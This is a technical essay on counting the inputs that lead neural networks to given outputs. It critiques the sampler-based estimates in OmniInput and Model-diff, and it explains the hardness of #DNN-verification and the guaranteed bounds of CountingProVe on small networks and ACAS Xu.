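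1. The bin at the peak cannot hold more images than exist, so its entropy S is at most ln(256^784) = 784 × 5.545, or about 4,347.
2. The sampler found images at a logit of 18, so that bin holds at least one image and its entropy is at least ln 1 = 0.
3. The difference in entropy between the two bins is therefore at most 4,347, and the reported 5,500 is too large by at least 1,153.

The real excess is probably much larger, because a bin that contains one image usually contains many more. If an image at 18 stayed in its bin while every pixel took any of four neighbouring shades, the bin would hold at least 4^784, or about e^1087, images, and the gap could be at most 3,260.

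An estimate can exceed the number of possible images because every step in the first round of Wang-Landau sampling adds 1 to the current bin. A walk that takes 5,000 more steps near -55 than near 18 raises the estimate at -55 by 5,000 more, whatever the true counts are. Later rounds are supposed to correct this.

Dai and Liu (2020), in *Wang-Landau algorithm as stochastic optimization and its acceleration*, help explain when the correction works. They show that the algorithm minimises a smooth, convex function by stepping downhill, with a Markov chain estimating the slope. A convex function has no false minima, so the algorithm can recover from an early error if the slope estimates are good and the run is long enough. A chain that mixes badly gives bad slope estimates. The published curve also comes from only the fifth round, so bad mixing and too short a run could both have contributed.

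Part of the finding still holds, because plain Wang-Landau sampling never got above -53, so images with much higher logits are certainly hard to find by random changes. Uniform sampling could confirm that they are rare. If none of a billion random images had a logit above -50, such images would make up at most about 3 in a billion of the total, with 95 per cent confidence. They would then be rarer than the others by a factor of at least e^19, but any claim of a larger factor would depend on the sampler.

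The factor of e^2000 for images at -20 is within the limit, but it comes from the same run as the impossible factor, so passing this check is little evidence that it is correct. The check also cannot rule out modest claims. Model-diff's thirtyfold difference between two GPT-2 models is a gap of only 3.4 units of entropy, far below any limit set by the size of the input space.

### How errors reach the precision

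OmniInput's precision is the average rating over all the accepted bins, weighted by their counts. Two bins are enough to show how an error in the counts affects it. The inputs in the first bin have an average rating of 0.8 and those in the second 0.2, and the second bin holds e^2, or 7.4, times as many inputs. The precision is

(0.8 + 0.2 × 7.4) / (1 + 7.4) = 0.27.

If the sampler misses the two units of entropy between the bins, they appear equally full, and the precision comes out as (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.50. Other gaps give these results, with the first bin's count set to 1:

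| Gap in entropy | Precision | Unnormalised recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 4,406 |

An error of two units is serious when the true gap is 2, but if the true gap is 10, an estimate of 8 still gives a precision of 0.20. Recall suffers even when the gap is large, because once the fuller bin dominates, each missing unit of entropy in that bin divides recall by almost e.

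The impossible factor for the digit classifier therefore does less damage to a claim about precision than one might expect. Whether the fullest accepted bin dominates by hundreds of units or by thousands, its rating is the precision. Getting the order of the bins wrong or rating the wrong images would damage the claim.

A sampler can easily lose two units by missing 86 per cent of the inputs in the second bin, for example because it found only one of several groups. The missed inputs may also deserve higher or lower ratings than the ones it found. If their average rating should be 0.6, the true average for the whole bin is 0.55 and the true precision is 0.58. The estimate of 0.50 is then fairly close, because the errors in the counts and ratings partly cancel. Correcting the counts but keeping the old ratings would give 0.27, which is much further from the truth.

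Human ratings add a random error, at most √(0.25 × 0.75 / 30) = 0.08 for 30 ratings with an average of 0.25. In the two-bin example, 30 ratings per bin leave an error of up to about 0.07 in the precision, compared with 0.23 from the missing entropy. Collecting more ratings reduces only the rating error. The formula holds only if the 30 texts are unrelated. If all 30 are variations on one sentence, they provide little more information than a single text, for which the error can be as large as 0.43.

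Model-diff's ratios of 1.03, 1.61 and 29.84 between the sizes of the models' sets correspond to entropy gaps of 0.03, 0.48 and 3.4. Even if Llama and Llama 2 had equally many texts in the range, the ratio would be 1.61 if the sampler found all of Llama 2's texts but missed 38 per cent of Llama's, none of them shared with Llama 2. To produce the ratio of 29.84 in the same way, it would have to miss 97 per cent of GPT-2 small's texts.

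Normalising by shared texts gives some protection, because the ratio stays the same if the sampler misses shared and unshared texts in the same proportion. A chain that stays in one region will not necessarily do this. It would help readers if every published ratio came with the size of the sampling error that would reverse it.

### When can anyone say that no such input exists?

If none of 200 independent samples from a bin shows a digit, digits could still make up 1.5 per cent of the bin, because at that rate 200 samples would miss them 5 per cent of the time. If the samples are so similar that they give only as much information as 20 independent ones, digits could make up 14 per cent. In a bin of e^2000 images, even 1.5 per cent is about e^1996 images.

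For the digit classifier, the sampled images with logits like those of the test images included no recognisable digit, even though the test set is full of digits with those logits. The sample is reasonable evidence that digits are a small part of these bins, but concluding that there are none would be wrong.

Showing that no input gives a certain output requires either a complete search or a proof. *Formal verification* aims for a proof. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a rule, such as "the output is never negative for inputs in this region", and either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

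Counting the inputs that break the rule is harder still. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that it is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist when each proposed solution is easy to check. Because the problem is #P-complete, a fast, exact method for counting these inputs would give a fast way to count the solutions to every problem in the class, which hardly anyone believes is possible. The proof builds a network from a logical formula so that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one input that breaks the rule.

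Approximate counting is also hard. Any method guaranteed to be right within some factor, even a factor of e^1000, must return zero exactly when the true count is zero. It would therefore also determine whether the count is above zero, which is an NP-complete problem. So unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient sampler can guarantee a count that is correct within any factor for every network.

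These results concern the hardest possible networks. They rule out a general guarantee, so a guarantee for a particular network must rest on specific properties of that network. Counting may be far easier for a network trained on digits than for one built to encode a logical puzzle, so the theorems do not show that any published count is wrong.

### Counters that come with a guarantee

Marzari and colleagues describe an exact method for small networks. A verifier checks whether a region of the input space contains any input that breaks the rule, and then whether it contains any that obeys it. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. Once every piece contains only one kind of input, the method adds up the sizes of the pieces whose inputs break the rule. In their example, a tiny network has two inputs between 0 and 1, each with two decimal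 places. Of the 10,201 possible input pairs, 8,951 break the rule, or 87.7 per cent.

Their approximate method, *CountingProVe*, avoids most of this work:

1. Sample some inputs that break the rule, and cut the region in two at their median along one coordinate.
2. Keep one of the two parts at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly in a fraction of a second.
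4. After s cuts, multiply the count by 2^s.

An input that breaks the rule remains after each cut with probability one half, so it is in the final piece after s cuts with probability 1/2^s. Multiplying the number of such inputs in the final piece by 2^s therefore gives the right total on average.

A single estimate could still be far too high. CountingProVe therefore divides each estimate by a small safety factor, 2^β, runs the procedure t times and keeps the lowest result. The reduced estimates average the true count divided by 2^β. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can exceed a multiple of its average, so each reduced estimate is too high with probability at most 2^-β. The lowest is too high only if all t are, which has probability at most 2^-βt. Marzari and colleagues set β to 0.02 and t to 350, which gives 2^-7, or 0.8 per cent. The lowest result is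 therefore a lower limit on the true count with 99.2 per cent confidence.

Running the same procedure on the inputs that obey the rule and subtracting the result from the total gives an upper limit. Marzari and colleagues give the same confidence for the resulting interval as for each limit alone. But either limit can fail, so the guaranteed confidence that both hold is closer to 98.4 per cent.

They tested both methods on small networks and on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that warn aircraft of possible collisions and that researchers often use to test verifiers. The table shows one network of each size:

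| Network | Exact share of inputs that break the rule | CountingProVe's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 20.78%, in 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6%, in 42 minutes |
| 5 inputs | No answer in 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22%, in 124 minutes |
| 10 inputs | No answer in 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23%, in 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.7, 5 inputs | No answer in 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22%, in 240 minutes |

CountingProVe also depends on sampling, but poor sampling widens its interval without invalidating the guarantee. If the sampled inputs are unrepresentative, the cuts are lopsided and the limits move further from the true count. With a Markov chain, poor sampling can leave the error bars narrow even though the estimate is wrong.

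So far, this protection is available only for very small problems, with ten inputs. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, and a text of 25 tokens draws each one from a vocabulary of 50,257. Intervals a few percentage points wide also give almost no information about rare outputs. If images above some logit make up e^-2000 of the input space, an upper limit of 3 per cent is correct but far too high to be useful. The lower limit would probably be zero, because it drops to zero if the final piece of even a single run contains none of these images.

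*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the same hardness result as its reason for using approximations with probabilistic bounds. Earlier methods for counting rule-breaking inputs worked on binarised networks, whose values are restricted to two levels. Marzari and colleagues point out that converting an ordinary network to this form generally changes which inputs break the rule, so a count for the converted network doesn't apply to the original.

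### Does a better sampler rescue the method?

In the OmniInput paper, Liu and colleagues accept that their analysis depends on the sampler, but argue that their method is "parallel to the development of the sampler". Better samplers may improve the sampled results, they write, but the way of using an output distribution to study a model will stay the same. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept, not a conclusive study of the models.

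This argument is right about the formulas. Given correct counts and representative samples, the precision formula is simple arithmetic, and the eight-digit test shows that it works when the sampler works. A researcher could replace the Markov chains with direct generation without changing the rest of the procedure.

The reply is a poor defence of the findings. The ranking of Llama above Llama 2, for example, came from particular chains, and the reply gives no reason to think that it would hold with better ones. Better sampling also need not bring the numbers steadily closer to the truth, although the word "improve" suggests that it does. In the two-bin example, correcting the counts without the ratings moved the estimate from 0.50 to 0.27, when the truth was 0.58. A user also has to know when a sampler is good enough to rely on, and OmniInput does not include the checks needed to establish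 that.

OmniInput relies most on its sampler when it compares two models, because each model is rated on its own samples. Liu and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment in which two models search the internet for fluent sentences. One returns sentences that only repeat words, while the other returns three fluent sentences and two with noisy words. They argue that the comparison is fair because both models had the same task and the same sentences to choose from, so the difference in what they return reflects a difference between the models.

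A difference between two models' samples reflects a difference between the models if the samples are the texts each model scores highest out of all possible texts, or if the sampler represents each model's scores faithfully. With a weak sampler, the samples may differ because one chain got stuck in repetitive text while the other happened to start somewhere better. Running several chains for each model from different starting points would help to separate the two explanations. If chains for the same model differ as much as chains for different models, the comparison shows nothing about the models.

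### Which inputs should count equally?

OmniInput and Model-diff give every input in the chosen space the same weight. Neither a perfect sampler nor more computation can show whether equal weighting is the right choice, because the results describe the model's behaviour only under the space and weighting the user chose.

In the two-bin example the correct precision is 0.27, because the second bin is fuller. If nine out of ten inputs the model receives in use came from the first bin, the precision would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Both figures are correct, and a better sampler won't bring them closer together. A serious error in the counts could change the precision just as much, so a reader who sees a surprising precision can't tell from the number alone whether the weighting or a counting error is responsible.

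Sampling errors shrink with more chains, longer runs and better proposals, but to change the weighting, the researcher has to specify another distribution of inputs and sample from that, as the studies of rare outputs do. Liu and colleagues note in Model-diff that their analysis works in other input spaces, and that one could even compare the sampled texts without weighting them by rho(z). That comparison would describe the texts the sampler prefers, mostly those with a low NLL, which some users might find more relevant than the huge number of texts near the top of the range.

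The collision-avoidance networks show that the problem remains even when the count has a guarantee. Under the rule in that test, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest of its five scores when another aircraft is far away and much slower. For the network in the table, between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent of the inputs in this region break the rule. Marzari and colleagues write that such a rate can be interpreted as the probability of violating the safety property. That is true if every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the region is equally likely. Real encounters follow flight paths and traffic rules, so the network might break the rule in a tenth of them, or in none.
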